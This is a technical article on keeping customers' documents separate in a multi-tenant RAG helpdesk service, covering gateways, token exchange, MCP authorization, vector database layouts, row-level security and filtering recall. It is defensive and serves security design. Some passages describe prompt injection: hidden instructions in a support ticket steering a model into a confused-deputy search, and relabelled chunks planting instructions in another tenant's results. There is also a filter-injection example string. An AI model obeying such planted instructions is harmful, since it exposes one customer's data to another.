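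The helpdesk company could also fix the client-run design by making every search endpoint check permission itself. A customer's software could then run the other steps and still receive only that customer's documents. Some operators may prefer this because server-run orchestration was slow in the tests. It added about three seconds to an answer, and with 25 concurrent requests the checked server-run version completed 2.6 requests a second, compared with 4.2 for the checked client-run version. Arceo and Narsing did not stream the answers, so users of a service that does would see the first words sooner.

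### What the result assumes

Arceo and Narsing say their server-run design leaks nothing for any set of questions, provided that four assumptions hold:

- **The login system ties each token to the right tenant.** A mock login service did this in the tests, so they provide no evidence about a real one.
- **Each document gets its owner's label at upload, and the label never changes.** If someone uploads Birch's price list under Alder's name, the check will let Alder read it.
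- **The model may leak anything in its prompt,** as mentioned earlier.
- **The vector database applies the filters it receives.** The database in the tests couldn't filter during a search, so OGX filtered the results afterward, which protects other tenants' documents but misses more of the user's own as the store grows.

Besides the compromised servers, insiders and timing attacks mentioned earlier, Arceo and Narsing exclude attempts to copy the model, and anything the model learned in training. If Birch's old press releases were in the training data, the assistant could repeat them to Alder without searching the store.

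### How much zero leaks can prove

If each probe has a probability *p* of leaking, and the probes are independent, the probability of seeing no leaks in *n* probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives a clean test at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 300 probes leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. With 90 probes, it is about 3.3%. The true rate may well be far lower, or zero. But if one probe in 200 leaked, a test with 300 probes would still find nothing 22% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same calculation for tests of harmful model output and finds that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean trials.

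A 1% leak rate would be far too high for the helpdesk company, because a dishonest Birch user who sent 1,000 probes in an afternoon would get about ten leaks. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million probes without a leak.

Running the same 300 probes against a second version with the same check doesn't halve the bound, because the two runs are not independent. A permission check is a fixed rule, so a probe that gets past it once will probably get past it every time. If all 300 questions take the same path through the software, they mostly test that path 300 times. The bound therefore covers only probes of the same kind, and one of Kaur's conditions is that the test inputs represent what the system will face in use.

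OGX once had a path that such probes could miss. Several operations on vector stores called the database directly and skipped the permission check, so users could reach stores they had no permission for, although the rule itself was correct. Higgins's *fix*, a code change from December 2025, routed the operations through the check and added tests to confirm that the software never contacts the database when authorization fails.

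The better reason to trust a permission check is how it works. Testing helps find places where the software doesn't run the check. Research on other systems offers some support for this. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed 118 studies of protections for RAG systems. Attackers who adapted to the defense recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text, but in only 4% of those that measured access control. Most of the studies did not test adaptive attackers, though, so the 4% may be low partly because such attacks weren't tried.

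### Could the gateway add the filter itself?

A gateway can carry searches as well as model calls, so it could use the identity it has already verified to add "only chunks that belong to Alder" to each of Alder's searches. This is the strongest case for leaving document access to the gateway, and some products already offer versions of this filtering.

In Kong's *AI RAG Injector Policy*, the gateway computes the question's embedding, searches the vector database and puts the results in the prompt. The operator groups documents into collections and lists who may read each collection. LiteLLM lets an operator register vector stores with the gateway and list which of them each virtual key may search. If Alder and Birch have separate stores and the operator lists only the tenant's own store for each key, a Birch key can't search Alder's store.

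In a shared store, though, the gateway can supply only the part of the permission rule that describes the user. The vector database has to match that part against each document's owner during the search. The design therefore works only if every search passes through the gateway and the database applies the condition it receives.

The gateway also has to build the condition correctly, and its default settings may not help. By default, a LiteLLM key with an empty list of stores can search any store that the gateway's credentials can reach. Operators can turn on a setting that denies access instead, but it does not yet cover people logged in to the dashboard. LiteLLM's lists also apply to whole stores, so if Alder and Birch shared one, permission to search it would cover both companies' chunks.

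Kong's documentation contradicts itself about collections that have no access rule. One passage says that empty general lists deny access, and another says that they allow it. An operator should test this before putting a customer's documents in such a collection. Kong also lets clients filter by tags, dates and other metadata, but only to narrow their results. These filters would be a bad way to separate tenants, because the client writes them, one mode also returns chunks that have no metadata, and by default the search continues despite an error in the filter.

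Some stores keep their own lists of who may read each document, so the gateway only has to pass on the user's identity. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Knowledge Bases* describes a request field that names the user for Amazon's document search service. LiteLLM forwards this field without checking it against the caller's key, so a caller could enter somebody else's name, as with `X-Tenant`. LiteLLM therefore advises operators to let only trusted callers search such stores.

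**Every search would have to pass through the gateway.** If the helpdesk application keeps its unrestricted login for the retrieval store, the gateway filters only the searches that the application sends through it. A nightly reporting job or a support tool with the same login could also bypass the filter. Microsoft recommends putting an API layer in front of the stores to apply the tenant rules, and says that other code should not be able to query the stores directly. That layer sits between the application and the database, and a gateway that handles only model calls is not on that path.

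Network settings also have to block routes that bypass the gateway. *CVE-2025-12805*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform. No network rule restricted access to the Llama Stack service, so a user in one part of a cluster could connect directly to another user's instance in a different part and might see or change its data.

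**The database has to apply the condition as intended.** Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. It inserted users' text into search filters without escaping special characters such as quotation marks. Here is a simplified filter for a Birch user who can choose a document category:

```
tenant == "birch" && category == "(the user's text)"
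```

If the user enters `returns" || tenant == "alder` as the category, the filter becomes:

```
tenant == "birch" && category == "returns" || tenant == "alder"
```

Because "and" (`&&`) takes precedence over "or" (`||`), this filter matches Birch's returns documents and every document Alder owns. If the gateway built its filters the same way, it could add the right tenant to every search and still return another tenant's documents. Spring fixed the flaw in versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3.

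A correct filter does not help if the database does not check who owns the data. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability list, reports that the Python version of ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, lacked an authorization check from version 0.4.17 onward. Any logged-in user could read, change or delete data in any tenant's collection. If a gateway let callers name a collection and relied on ChromaDB to reject requests for other tenants' data, a Birch user could access Alder's data by naming its collection.

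Even a database with a working check may have older endpoints that skip it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45832*, ChromaDB's version 1 endpoints for collections passed no tenant to the authorization code, so an attacker could use them to bypass the access rules. A gateway could block those endpoints, but callers who can connect to the database directly could still use them.

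## How does a tenant's identity reach the retrieval store?

In the helpdesk service, the application sits between the gateway, which verifies the caller, and the store, which applies the ownership rule. For the store to return only Alder's chunks, Alder's identity has to pass from the gateway through the application to the store without anyone being able to change it.

Suppose an Alder agent's question about kettles arrives at 10:02 with the agent's token.

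1. The gateway deletes any `X-Tenant` header the client sent, as in the routing rule earlier, along with any other header that the company's services use for identity. It does this before anything else, because a route that skips the login check would otherwise pass the client's header along. Header names ignore case, and some web frameworks treat `X_Tenant` and `X-Tenant` as the same header, so the gateway has to delete every spelling.

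2. The gateway verifies the token, as described earlier, and establishes that the caller is agent 417 of Alder.

3. It attaches a short-lived signed token of its own, which contains the agent, the tenant and the intended recipient.

4. The application verifies that token and sends an identity token to the store with the question's embedding. It does not write the ownership condition.

5. The store verifies the token it receives, opens a session limited to Alder, and runs the search inside it. If the database can't verify tokens, a small service in front of it can. A search that arrives without a token gets an error.

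Here the application doesn't write the condition "only chunks that belong to Alder", so it can't leak Birch's returns policy by leaving that condition out, as the application in the first section could.

OGX, the server that Arceo and Narsing tested, converts the claims from a login system into attributes such as roles, teams and projects. The server checks these attributes when a request reaches an API route, when it looks up which store to use, and when it reads from storage. The last check covers requests that reached the storage code by some other path.

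### Three ways to carry the identity

The simplest way to pass a tenant's identity to the retrieval store is a plain header that the gateway adds, such as `X-Tenant: alder`. The gateway can instead pass the identity in a token that it signs. In a third approach, the login service issues a token, and each service exchanges it for a new one before calling the next service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the IETF standard for that exchange.

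| Carrier | Who could forge it | What the receiving service must check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain header | Anyone who can connect to the service | That the connection really comes from the gateway |
| Token signed by the gateway | Anyone with the gateway's signing key | Signature, issuer, audience and expiry |
| Exchanged token | Anyone with the login service's signing key | The same, and whether the calling service may act for this user |

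A plain header naming the tenant can be good enough between the gateway and the application if a network rule or client certificate blocks all other callers. It is a poor choice between the application and the store, because an attacker who took over the application could put any tenant's name in the header. The store would then be no safer than if the application had an unrestricted login.

With a signed token, the same attacker can use only the identities of people whose tokens reach the application. But the token can be reused. If the application forwards the gateway's token to the store, the token has to list both as audiences, and either one can then send it to the other until it expires. This hardly matters with two services, but if twenty share tokens this way, an attacker who breaks into the least important one gets tokens that work at all the others.

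### How a token exchange works

In an exchange, each token has a single audience. Suppose the application holds a token for agent 417 that is valid only at the application. It sends the login service this request:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| `subject_token` | The agent's token |
| `actor_token` | The application's own token |
| `audience` | `helpdesk-store` |
| `scope` | `search` |

The login service verifies both tokens, decides whether the application may act for this agent, and returns a token with these claims:

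```
{ "iss": "helpdesk-login",
  "sub": "agent-417",
  "tenant": "alder",
  "aud": "helpdesk-store",
  "exp": 1796119380,
  "scope": "search",
  "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-app",
           "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-gateway" } } }
```

The subject is still the agent. The `act` (actor) claim identifies the program now acting for the agent, and the `act` claim nested inside it records that the gateway handled the request earlier. The store may base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, because the standard treats earlier actors as history.

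Jones and colleagues call this delegation. If the application leaves out its own token, it gets an impersonation token instead, and the store can't distinguish the application from the agent. Delegation is better here because the store's logs then record both the application and the agent.

The login service should also make the application prove its own identity. Otherwise, anyone who steals an agent's token can exchange it for tokens that work at other services. An optional claim, `may_act`, lists who may act for the user. If Alder's tokens list only the gateway and the helpdesk application, an attacker who breaks into the reports site can't exchange the tokens found there.

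A service that requests several permissions for several destinations at once gets every permission at every destination. If the application requests "search" and "write" for both the store and the ticket system, it can write to the store, which it may never need to do. Making a separate request for each destination avoids this.

Revoking the original token doesn't revoke the new one by default. The new token above expires at 10:03, a minute after the exchange. If an administrator cancels the agent's original token at 10:02:10, the store will accept the new one for another 50 seconds. If the new token lasted an hour, the store could accept it for nearly an hour after the cancellation.

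The exchange also requires a call to the login service at each hop, unless the application caches the result, and it needs an initial token. If Alder's software uses a virtual key, the gateway has to sign a token that identifies Alder but no particular person, and the login service has to accept the gateway as a token issuer.

The standard leaves the contents of the new token to the issuer, so the helpdesk company has to configure its login service to copy the tenant's identity into it. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal to the IETF, that existing standards don't define one consistent way to represent programs acting for people. Two companies that both support token exchange may therefore need to agree on what their tokens contain.

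The helpdesk company can reasonably start with a short-lived token signed by the gateway, and have the gateway issue a separate one for the store. Token exchange is worth the extra work when there are many services, or when the company doesn't want the gateway's key to be able to create an identity for anyone.

### When a tool searches with its own login

Suppose Alder lets only its managers read notes about product recalls. Agent 417, who is not a manager, asks the assistant for those notes. The assistant calls its search tool, which logs in to the store with its own credential. That credential can read everything, so the store returns the notes.

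The store's check worked, but it checked the tool's permissions instead of the agent's. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. Arceo and Narsing list it among the main weaknesses of AI agents, which normally call tools with their own credential. Even if the person asking is honest, a hidden instruction in a support ticket can make the model run the same search for someone who has no account.

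The remedy is to require permission from both. With a delegation token, the store can look up what the agent may read and what the tool may read, and return only what is on both lists:

| Documents | May agent 417 read them? | May the tool read them? | Returned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder's manuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alder's recall notes | No | Yes | No |
| Alder's staff rota | Yes | No | No |
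| Birch's manuals | No | Yes | No |

Consent screens can also create a confused deputy. Suppose the helpdesk company's MCP server connects assistants to an outside file-sharing service and uses one client ID there for all its users. An Alder manager approves the connection once, and the file service sets a cookie to remember the approval. An attacker then registers their own software with the MCP server and sends the manager a link. When the manager clicks it, the file service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to the manager's files. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires such a server to get the user's consent for each new client before contacting the outside service.

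### Why MCP forbids forwarding the client's token

MCP forbids a tool from forwarding the user's token to the store, which would otherwise let the tool avoid using its own broad login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) currently states that a server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client." The token for the call to the store must come from the store's own authorization server.

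If the store accepted forwarded tokens, it would have to drop its audience check, because those tokens are meant for the MCP server. A client could then send its token directly to the store, bypassing the MCP server's rate limits and monitoring. The store's logs would also show the wrong source for each request. Model Context Protocol adds that a server that only relays requests today may need its own security controls later, and that separate tokens make them easier to add.

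Some developers object that the rule bans the easy method without offering an alternative. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) said that the June 2025 version had no standard way for a server to authenticate to the service behind it, so even official implementations could not follow the advice. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) pointed to an open request for MCP to support token exchange explicitly, and said every company was improvising in the meantime.

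If an outside service, such as a file-sharing company, has a login system that doesn't support token exchange, the MCP server has to send each user through a separate login there and store the resulting tokens, which attackers may then try to steal. This is much less of a problem for the helpdesk company's own store, because one login service can issue tokens for both the MCP server and the store.

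### Where the identity gets lost

A service that trusts the `X-Tenant` header is safe only while the gateway alone can reach it, and internal services often become reachable by accident. mdpsec's *GraphQL Auth Bypass on Observability Platform Allows Cross-Tenant Read and Write* (2026) reports that a few internal-only calls at an unnamed software company lacked a login check, so anyone on the internet could read 15,915 of its customers' records. A store that requires a signed token from every caller is protected even when a network rule is missing, as one was in OpenShift AI.

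Software that handles a request on its way to the retrieval store can drop the tenant's identity. In PayPal's gateway, the control service attaches details about the caller to each request, but Envoy silently discards any that its settings don't allow. PayPal used these details for usage records, and Sasidharan and colleagues report that every column built from them was empty, which only an end-to-end test with a real copy of Envoy revealed. If a search depended on these details, an empty tenant would have to produce an error, because a search with no tenant can easily become a search of every tenant's data.

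**Shared connections.** Opening a database connection takes time, so applications keep a pool of open ones and reuse them. InstaTunnel's *Multi-Tenant Leakage* (2026) describes how a pooled connection can carry one tenant's identity into another's request. In the helpdesk service, it would go like this:

1. Alder's request takes connection 42 and sets its tenant to "alder".
2. The request crashes, and the application returns the connection to the pool without clearing the setting.
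3. Birch's request takes connection 42. It goes through a piece of code that forgets to set the tenant.
4. The database applies its rules correctly, for Alder, and the Birch user gets Alder's documents.

The application should set the tenant inside a transaction, using a setting that the database discards when the transaction ends. Then the code in step 3, which doesn't set a tenant, runs without one, and the database can refuse its search. Without this change, refusing searches that have no tenant would not help, because connection 42 would still have one.

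The same mistake can happen in memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) reports a flaw in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of MCP's official TypeScript toolkit. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) explains that if a server reused one connection-handling object for several clients, their message numbers could collide. If an Alder client and a Birch client each send a message numbered 7, Alder's answer can go to Birch, because the object matches answers to clients by number. Checking both clients' tokens correctly would not prevent this. GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions* (2026) adds that clients could share authentication details and the results of tool calls.

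A background job, such as one that summarizes each customer's tickets every week at 3 a.m., has no user token to pass on because nobody is logged in. The easy solution is to give the job a login that can read everything, but that makes it a confused deputy. It is safer to run the job once per customer, with a token limited to that customer. The job's instructions usually come from a queue, and a tenant name in a queue message is no more trustworthy than one in a plain header, because anyone who can write to the queue can choose it.

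Jobs that load documents need even more care than searches, because a wrong owner label, like the one on the price list in the previous section, affects every later search, while a search with the wrong identity leaks data only once. The job should take the owner from the verified upload request, never from a file name or folder.

A retry can fail because the token for the store has expired. Suppose the store is busy at 10:02:50, the token expires at 10:03, and the application tries again at 10:03:10. A programmer may get the retry to succeed by falling back to the application's own login, but that returns chunks from both customers. The application should instead exchange the agent's token again if it is still valid, and otherwise return an error. A retry from a queue hours later also needs a fresh permission check, because the agent may have lost access since.

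**Long conversations.** The application usually sends the earlier part of a conversation to the model with each new question, including chunks it retrieved before. If an Alder manager changes jobs at noon and loses access to the recall notes, a conversation that retrieved them at 11:00 still contains them. The store can refuse new searches but can't remove text the application has saved. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversations separately for each tenant and checking authorization on every turn, although their experiments did not measure leaks through conversation history. To act on that check, the application has to save each chunk's identifier with its text so that it can remove chunks the user is no longer allowed to read.

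An application also creates a risk if it treats a conversation ID as proof of identity. The Model Context Protocol documentation advises servers to store conversation data under a key that combines the conversation ID with the user ID from the verified token. Agent 417's conversation is then stored as `agent-417:conv-88`. If Birch's agent 902 guesses `conv-88`, the server looks for `agent-902:conv-88` and finds nothing.

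### An hour without permission filters at Linear

Linear makes a project-tracking tool for software teams. Each customer has a workspace, and within it some teams are private. On March 24, 2026, workspace members could get data from private teams they didn't belong to, according to the company's *Post mortem on Linear security incident on March 24th, 2026* (Finnigan, 2026).

When a user's software requests data, Linear works out which teams the user belongs to and adds permission filters to the query. An engineer wrote a change to speed this up by skipping filters that could never match a given user. As a precaution, Linear switched it on for only one internal workspace. But in the code that switched it off for everyone else, one variable hid another of the same name. This bug removed all the user-specific filters instead of restoring the full set.

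The queries then ran without them. In outline, the query code worked like this:

```
WRONG
filters = permission filters for this user
return every record that passes all the filters
```

If the list of filters is empty, every record passes. A safer version stops first:

```
RIGHT
filters = permission filters for this user
if there are no filters, refuse
return every record that passes all the filters
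```

Linear knew each user's identity throughout, and that identity reached the query code, but the restrictions that should have come with it did not. Colleagues had reviewed the change and it had passed its tests, but those tests covered the new code only when it was switched on.

The change went live at 00:07 UTC and Linear reverted it at 01:10. In between, about 7,000 copies of the app downloaded a full set of data, which may have included private teams' records. The web and desktop apps did not display those records, but they could be stored in the app's local database, so Linear forced the apps to clear their saved data at 03:23. Digest emails had already gone out, and in some workspaces one person received notifications for the entire workspace. The missing filters affected writes as well as reads, since one background task archived notifications for whole workspaces instead of single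 users.

Outside programs got normal results when they asked for a specific issue or team they could already see, but they may have received private data when they made broader queries. A RAG search considers every chunk in the store, so the same bug in the helpdesk service would probably affect most questions.

No data left its own workspace, so this was like Alder's agents reading the managers' recall notes. Linear's boundary between customers presumably did not depend on the filters that disappeared. The helpdesk company can copy that separation by fixing the tenant when the store opens the session and applying the rules for individual users afterward, so that a bug in those rules can't change the tenant.

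Linear has since added tests of its permission boundaries for different roles, guest accounts and login methods, and plans to monitor for unusual behavior in its authorization code. The helpdesk company could add a simpler test to every release that checks whether the store returns an error when it receives a search with no identity attached.

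## How does the retrieval store enforce isolation itself?

When a search arrives with Alder's verified identity, the store has to keep Birch's chunks out of the results. How easily a bug can let them in depends on how the helpdesk company lays out its data. The company can give each tenant its own database, its own collection in a shared database (some products call a collection an index), or its own compartment in a shared collection (vendors call these namespaces, partitions or shards). It can also put everyone's chunks in one collection and label each chunk with its owner.

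| Layout | What keeps Birch's chunks out of Alder's search | What a search with no tenant name exposes | Cost with many small tenants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate database | The login, if each tenant has its own | Nothing, because the search has no database to run in | Highest, since idle tenants still take up resources |
| Separate collection | The store searches only the collection named in the request | Nothing, because the search fails | High, since every collection has a fixed overhead |
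| Namespace, partition or shard | The store searches only the compartment named in the request | Nothing in some products, every tenant's chunks in others | Low in products designed for it |
| Shared index with a tenant field | A filter on every search | Every tenant's chunks | Lowest overhead, but some products charge for scanning the whole index |

If the application uses one login for all tenants and sends the wrong tenant name, such as "birch" instead of "alder", the store searches Birch's data in any of these layouts. To prevent this, the store has to take the tenant from the verified token, as the previous section describes, or give each tenant a login that works only for its own data.

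### What separation costs

Zilliz's *Implement Multi-tenancy* lists similar options for the cloud version of Milvus, an open-source vector database that Zilliz develops. Giving each tenant a separate database provides strong isolation and the best search performance, according to Zilliz's *Designing Multi-Tenancy RAG with Milvus*, but it can waste resources when a tenant is inactive. These databases run in one Milvus cluster, so the tenants still share servers and a login system.

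Qdrant, another open-source vector database, limits each of its cloud clusters to 1,000 collections by default. Its *Configure Multitenancy* recommends a separate collection for each tenant only when a limited number of tenants need strict isolation.

For small tenants, the fixed overhead can exceed the data. Weaviate, a third vector database, stores data in shards, and its *Multi Tenancy requires a paradigm shift* (2023) puts the overhead of an empty shard at 5.6 MB in the software of the time. With one shard per tenant, that comes to 28 GB for 5,000 tenants and 5.6 TB for a million. A helpdesk customer with 500 chunks has only about 1.5 MB of embeddings, if each embedding is 768 four-byte numbers.

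Weaviate builds tenants into the database. According to its *Multi-tenancy operations*, each tenant has its own shard, and every read, write or search in a multi-tenant collection must name a tenant. Operators can also deactivate a tenant that is seldom used or move its data to cheaper cloud storage. Weaviate's *Tenant states* notes that the data is unavailable in both states, so the first search after a month without use would have to wait.

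Pinecone, a hosted vector database, recommends a namespace per tenant. The limit ranges from 100 to 1,000,000 namespaces per index, depending on the plan. Pinecone's *Implement multitenancy* compares prices for 100 tenants with 1 GB each. Searching one tenant's namespace costs 1 read unit, while searching a single shared namespace with a tenant filter costs 100, because Pinecone scans all the data whatever the filter. The same document describes namespaces as physical isolation because Pinecone's serverless version stores each one separately, but Pinecone elsewhere describes the separation as only logical. Either way, the request names the namespace, so isolation depends on the code choosing the correct one.

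Other vendors prefer the tenant field. MongoDB's *Multi-tenant architecture* recommends one collection for all tenants, and Qdrant recommends the same when there are many small tenants. If an operator marks a field as the tenant field, Qdrant stores each tenant's chunks together so that a search can read them in one pass.

Qdrant also supports a mixture, in which large tenants have their own shards and small ones share a fallback shard. Each request names the tenant's own shard and the fallback, and Qdrant uses the fallback if the tenant has no shard. Suppose Alder is large, Birch is small, and a programmer forgets the tenant filter. Alder's searches still return only Alder's chunks because they run in Alder's shard, but Birch's searches can return chunks from any small tenant. A test that used only Alder's account would therefore miss the mistake.

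Shared indexes can also leak a little information through their search scores. Keyword search gives rare words more weight than common ones, and by default Qdrant counts words across the whole shard. If Birch's documents mention recalls constantly, the word "recall" counts for less in Alder's searches. If only Alder and Birch share the shard, an Alder user who sees the score for "recall" drop on an unchanged document could guess that Birch has started writing about a recall. Qdrant treats the shared count as a ranking problem, and since version 1.19.0 a search can limit the count to one tenant.

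With two customers, the helpdesk company can easily maintain a collection for each. With several hundred small ones, a compartment per tenant seems the best compromise, as long as the product rejects requests without a tenant name. A forgotten name then causes an error, which engineers are much more likely to notice than a leak.

### Who labels the chunks

All these layouts fail if a chunk is stored in the wrong place at upload. Suppose an Alder manager uploads a returns policy and the service cuts it into 40 chunks. The service takes the owner from the verified upload request, as described earlier, and labels each chunk with "alder" and a document identifier.

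The label must also never change, as Arceo and Narsing assume. If a Birch user could relabel a chunk as Alder's, they could plant hidden instructions in Alder's search results without sending Alder anything, so no user request should be able to update the tenant field. If Alder takes over some of Birch's documents, the company can upload them again under Alder and delete the originals.

Chunk identifiers can also break isolation. Many databases offer an "upsert", which inserts a new record or replaces the existing one with the same identifier. If clients choose their own identifiers in a shared index, Birch could write a chunk numbered 7 and overwrite Alder's chunk 7. The service can prevent this by generating the identifiers itself.

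The store also needs a rule for chunks with no label. Agno's *Per-User Isolation*, part of the documentation for an AI agent toolkit, describes a setup where documents uploaded without an owner are visible to everyone. This is convenient for public manuals, but it also exposes a private note if someone forgets to fill in the owner. It is safer to reject unlabelled chunks and require an explicit label, such as "shared", for anything meant for everyone.

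A misspelled label usually hides documents instead of leaking them. Weaviate can automatically create a tenant when an upload names one that doesn't exist. This feature is off by default, and the documentation warns that turning it on would make "TenantOne", "tenantOne" and "TenntOne" three different tenants. Alder's agents would never find a manual filed under "aldr", and it would remain in the store after the company deleted "alder".

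**Deletion.** When Alder leaves, the company can delete all of Alder's chunks by deleting its namespace in Pinecone or its tenant in Weaviate. Weaviate ignores unknown names in a deletion request, so the company should check afterward that the tenant is gone, in case the name was misspelled. In a shared index, deletion relies on a filter, and leaving it out could erase every customer's documents. Deleting a single document requires finding all its chunks, so each chunk needs the document's identifier as well as the owner's.

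**Sharing.** Alder and Birch may both need the safety sheet for the same heating element. Giving each tenant its own copy takes a little more space but keeps permissions and deletion simple. The company can instead keep common documents in a separate collection that every tenant may read, in which case the application searches both that collection and the tenant's own data, then merges the results. In Weaviate's version of this, a tenant's records may link to a collection without tenants or to the same tenant's own records, but not to another tenant's.

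A third option is to list the permitted readers on each chunk, which works for groups but works badly for individuals. Pinecone limits each list in a filter to 10,000 values, and recommends filtering by organization, project or role instead of by long lists of user IDs.

### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database. With an extension called pgvector it can also store and search embeddings, so one table can hold each chunk's text, embedding and owner. Its row-level security feature adds a condition to every query on a table, including queries whose author forgot about tenants. For the helpdesk company's table, the setup could be:

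```sql
ALTER TABLE chunks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE chunks FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY tenant_only ON chunks
  USING (tenant = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

The policy makes a row visible only if its `tenant` column matches a setting called `app.tenant`. When Alder's question arrives, the service in front of the database verifies the token and runs:

```sql
BEGIN;
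SET LOCAL app.tenant = 'alder';
SELECT body FROM chunks
  ORDER BY embedding <=> '[0.12, -0.48, ...]'
  LIMIT 5;
COMMIT;
```

The `<=>` operator measures the distance between two embeddings. The query has no tenant filter, but PostgreSQL adds the policy's tenant condition and returns only Alder's chunks. The same policy covers writes, so this session can't insert a chunk labelled "birch" or relabel one of Alder's.

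Several things can switch this protection off without causing an error:

- **Table owners.** By default, policies do not apply to the role that owns the table, and many applications log in with the role that created their tables. Every search then returns everyone's rows. The `FORCE` line above extends the policy to the owner.

- **Privileged roles.** Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute skip all policies, even with `FORCE`. The application needs an ordinary role, and so do its tests, because a search run as administrator never exercises the policy.

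- **Views.** A view is a saved query that other queries can use like a table. By default it reads the table with the permissions of whoever owns the view, so one created by an administrator can show Birch's rows to Alder.

- **Settings that last too long.** `SET LOCAL` expires with the transaction, while plain `SET` lasts as long as the connection and so allows the connection 42 leak from the previous section. With `SET LOCAL`, a later query that sets no tenant gets either an error or no rows, as long as no tenant's name is an empty string.

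Shared documents create another risk. An engineer might let every tenant read them by changing the condition to `tenant IN (current_setting('app.tenant'), 'shared')`. PostgreSQL also applies this condition to writes unless the policy has a separate `WITH CHECK` condition. Any Birch user who can upload could then add text labeled `shared` that the assistant shows to Alder.

Row-level security does not apply to uniqueness checks. If file names must be unique across the table, a Birch user who uploads `kettle-recall.pdf` and gets a "duplicate" error learns that another customer has a file with that name. Making names unique within each tenant fixes this.

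The policy protects well against a forgetful programmer but much less well against an attacker who can run their own SQL, because the attacker can change `app.tenant` to "birch". The company could instead give each tenant its own database role and have the policy check the role's name. Then Alder's login could not switch to Birch's role, but tenants could no longer easily share a pool of connections.

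### Why filtering after the search loses results

Row-level security keeps Birch's chunks from Alder, but it can also leave Alder with too few of its own.

Comparing a question with every embedding gets slow as a store grows, so vector databases often use approximate indexes. The most common, HNSW, is a graph that links each embedding to others like it. A search starts at one embedding, follows links to embeddings closer to the question, and keeps a list of the best candidates so far.

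With post-filtering, the store collects candidates, then discards those the caller may not see. With pre-filtering, it applies the access rule during the search, so other tenants' chunks don't take up places in the results.

Suppose Alder owns 1% of the chunks and the application wants five results. It fetches 25 candidates to allow for some losses. If Alder's chunks are no likelier than anyone else's to match, the expected number of usable results is

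25 × 0.01 = 0.25

and the chance of getting none at all is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. For five usable results on average, the store has to fetch

5 ÷ 0.01 = 500

candidates. Even then, it would come up short of five about 44% of the time, and it would need more than 900 to get five results in 95% of searches.

Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with sqlite-vec, the database they had used in their leak tests. OGX fetched five times as many results as it needed and then filtered them. Recall at 5 is the share of the five best permitted chunks that the search returns.

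| Chunks in the store | Recall at 5 | Search time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.000 | 3.8 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 3.9 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 5.2 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 11.4 ms |

No chunks leaked at any store size, but at 50,000 the search found only one in 500 of the chunks it should have returned. Recall fell in exact proportion as the store grew, which suggests the test data was very regular. In a real store, Alder's questions would tend to match Alder's own documents, so recall would probably fall more slowly. Alder and Birch are a bad case, though, because their documents cover the same products.

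An agent can't easily tell this failure from a missing document. The assistant may report that Alder has no policy on faulty kettles, or make one up. The search also stays fast, so monitoring of response times would show nothing unusual.

### Does pgvector filter during the search?

Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus for production because these databases can apply the tenant filter during the search. They report a recall of 1.000 at every size for databases that do. This is only partly right for pgvector. According to its *README*, PostgreSQL applies filters after scanning an approximate index. If a condition matches 10% of rows, a search with the default list of 40 candidates returns four rows on average. For Alder, which has 1% of the chunks, it would return an average of 0.4.

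The claim holds when pgvector runs without an approximate index, which is the default. Without one, pgvector compares the question with every row that passes the filter, so recall is perfect. When an engineer adds an HNSW index to speed up searches, the same query returns fewer results. Row-level security doesn't prevent this, because PostgreSQL treats the policy's condition as another filter.

pgvector's documentation offers several remedies:

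- **An ordinary index on the tenant column.** PostgreSQL finds Alder's rows first and compares the question with each of them. The documentation suggests starting here, and notes that it works well when the condition matches a small share of rows. If Alder has 10,000 chunks out of a million, each search takes about 8 million multiplications with 768-number embeddings, which is little work for a modern processor.

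- **A longer candidate list.** Raising it from 40 to 200 would give Alder two results on average instead of 0.4, and slow down every search.

- **Iterative scans.** Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can continue through the index until it has enough permitted rows. PostgreSQL's *pgvector 0.8.0 released* (2024) presents this as a cure for "overfiltering". It is off by default, as Crunchy Data's *Hybrid Search Patterns with Postgres and pgvector* points out, and it stops after about 20,000 rows unless the operator raises the limit. Those rows would include about 200 of Alder's, but only two from a tenant with one chunk in 10,000.

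- **Separate indexes or partitions.** With a few tenants, each can have its own partial index, which covers only that tenant's rows. With many, the documentation suggests partitioning the table, so that a search for Alder never touches Birch's chunks.

For the helpdesk company, the ordinary index is probably enough until one customer grows very large. Whatever it chooses, it should run a sample of each tenant's questions through both an exact search and the live one, and compare the results. The sqlite-vec store would get a perfect score on a test that checked only for leaks, because such a test doesn't detect results the search misses.

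### Indexes built around permissions

Filtering inside an HNSW graph is hard because the route between two of Alder's chunks may run through Birch's. A search that skipped Birch's chunks could get stuck before reaching the best match. Qdrant addresses this by building extra links among chunks with the same tenant label. Operators can switch off the general graph and keep only those links, which speeds up indexing but slows searches across all tenants.

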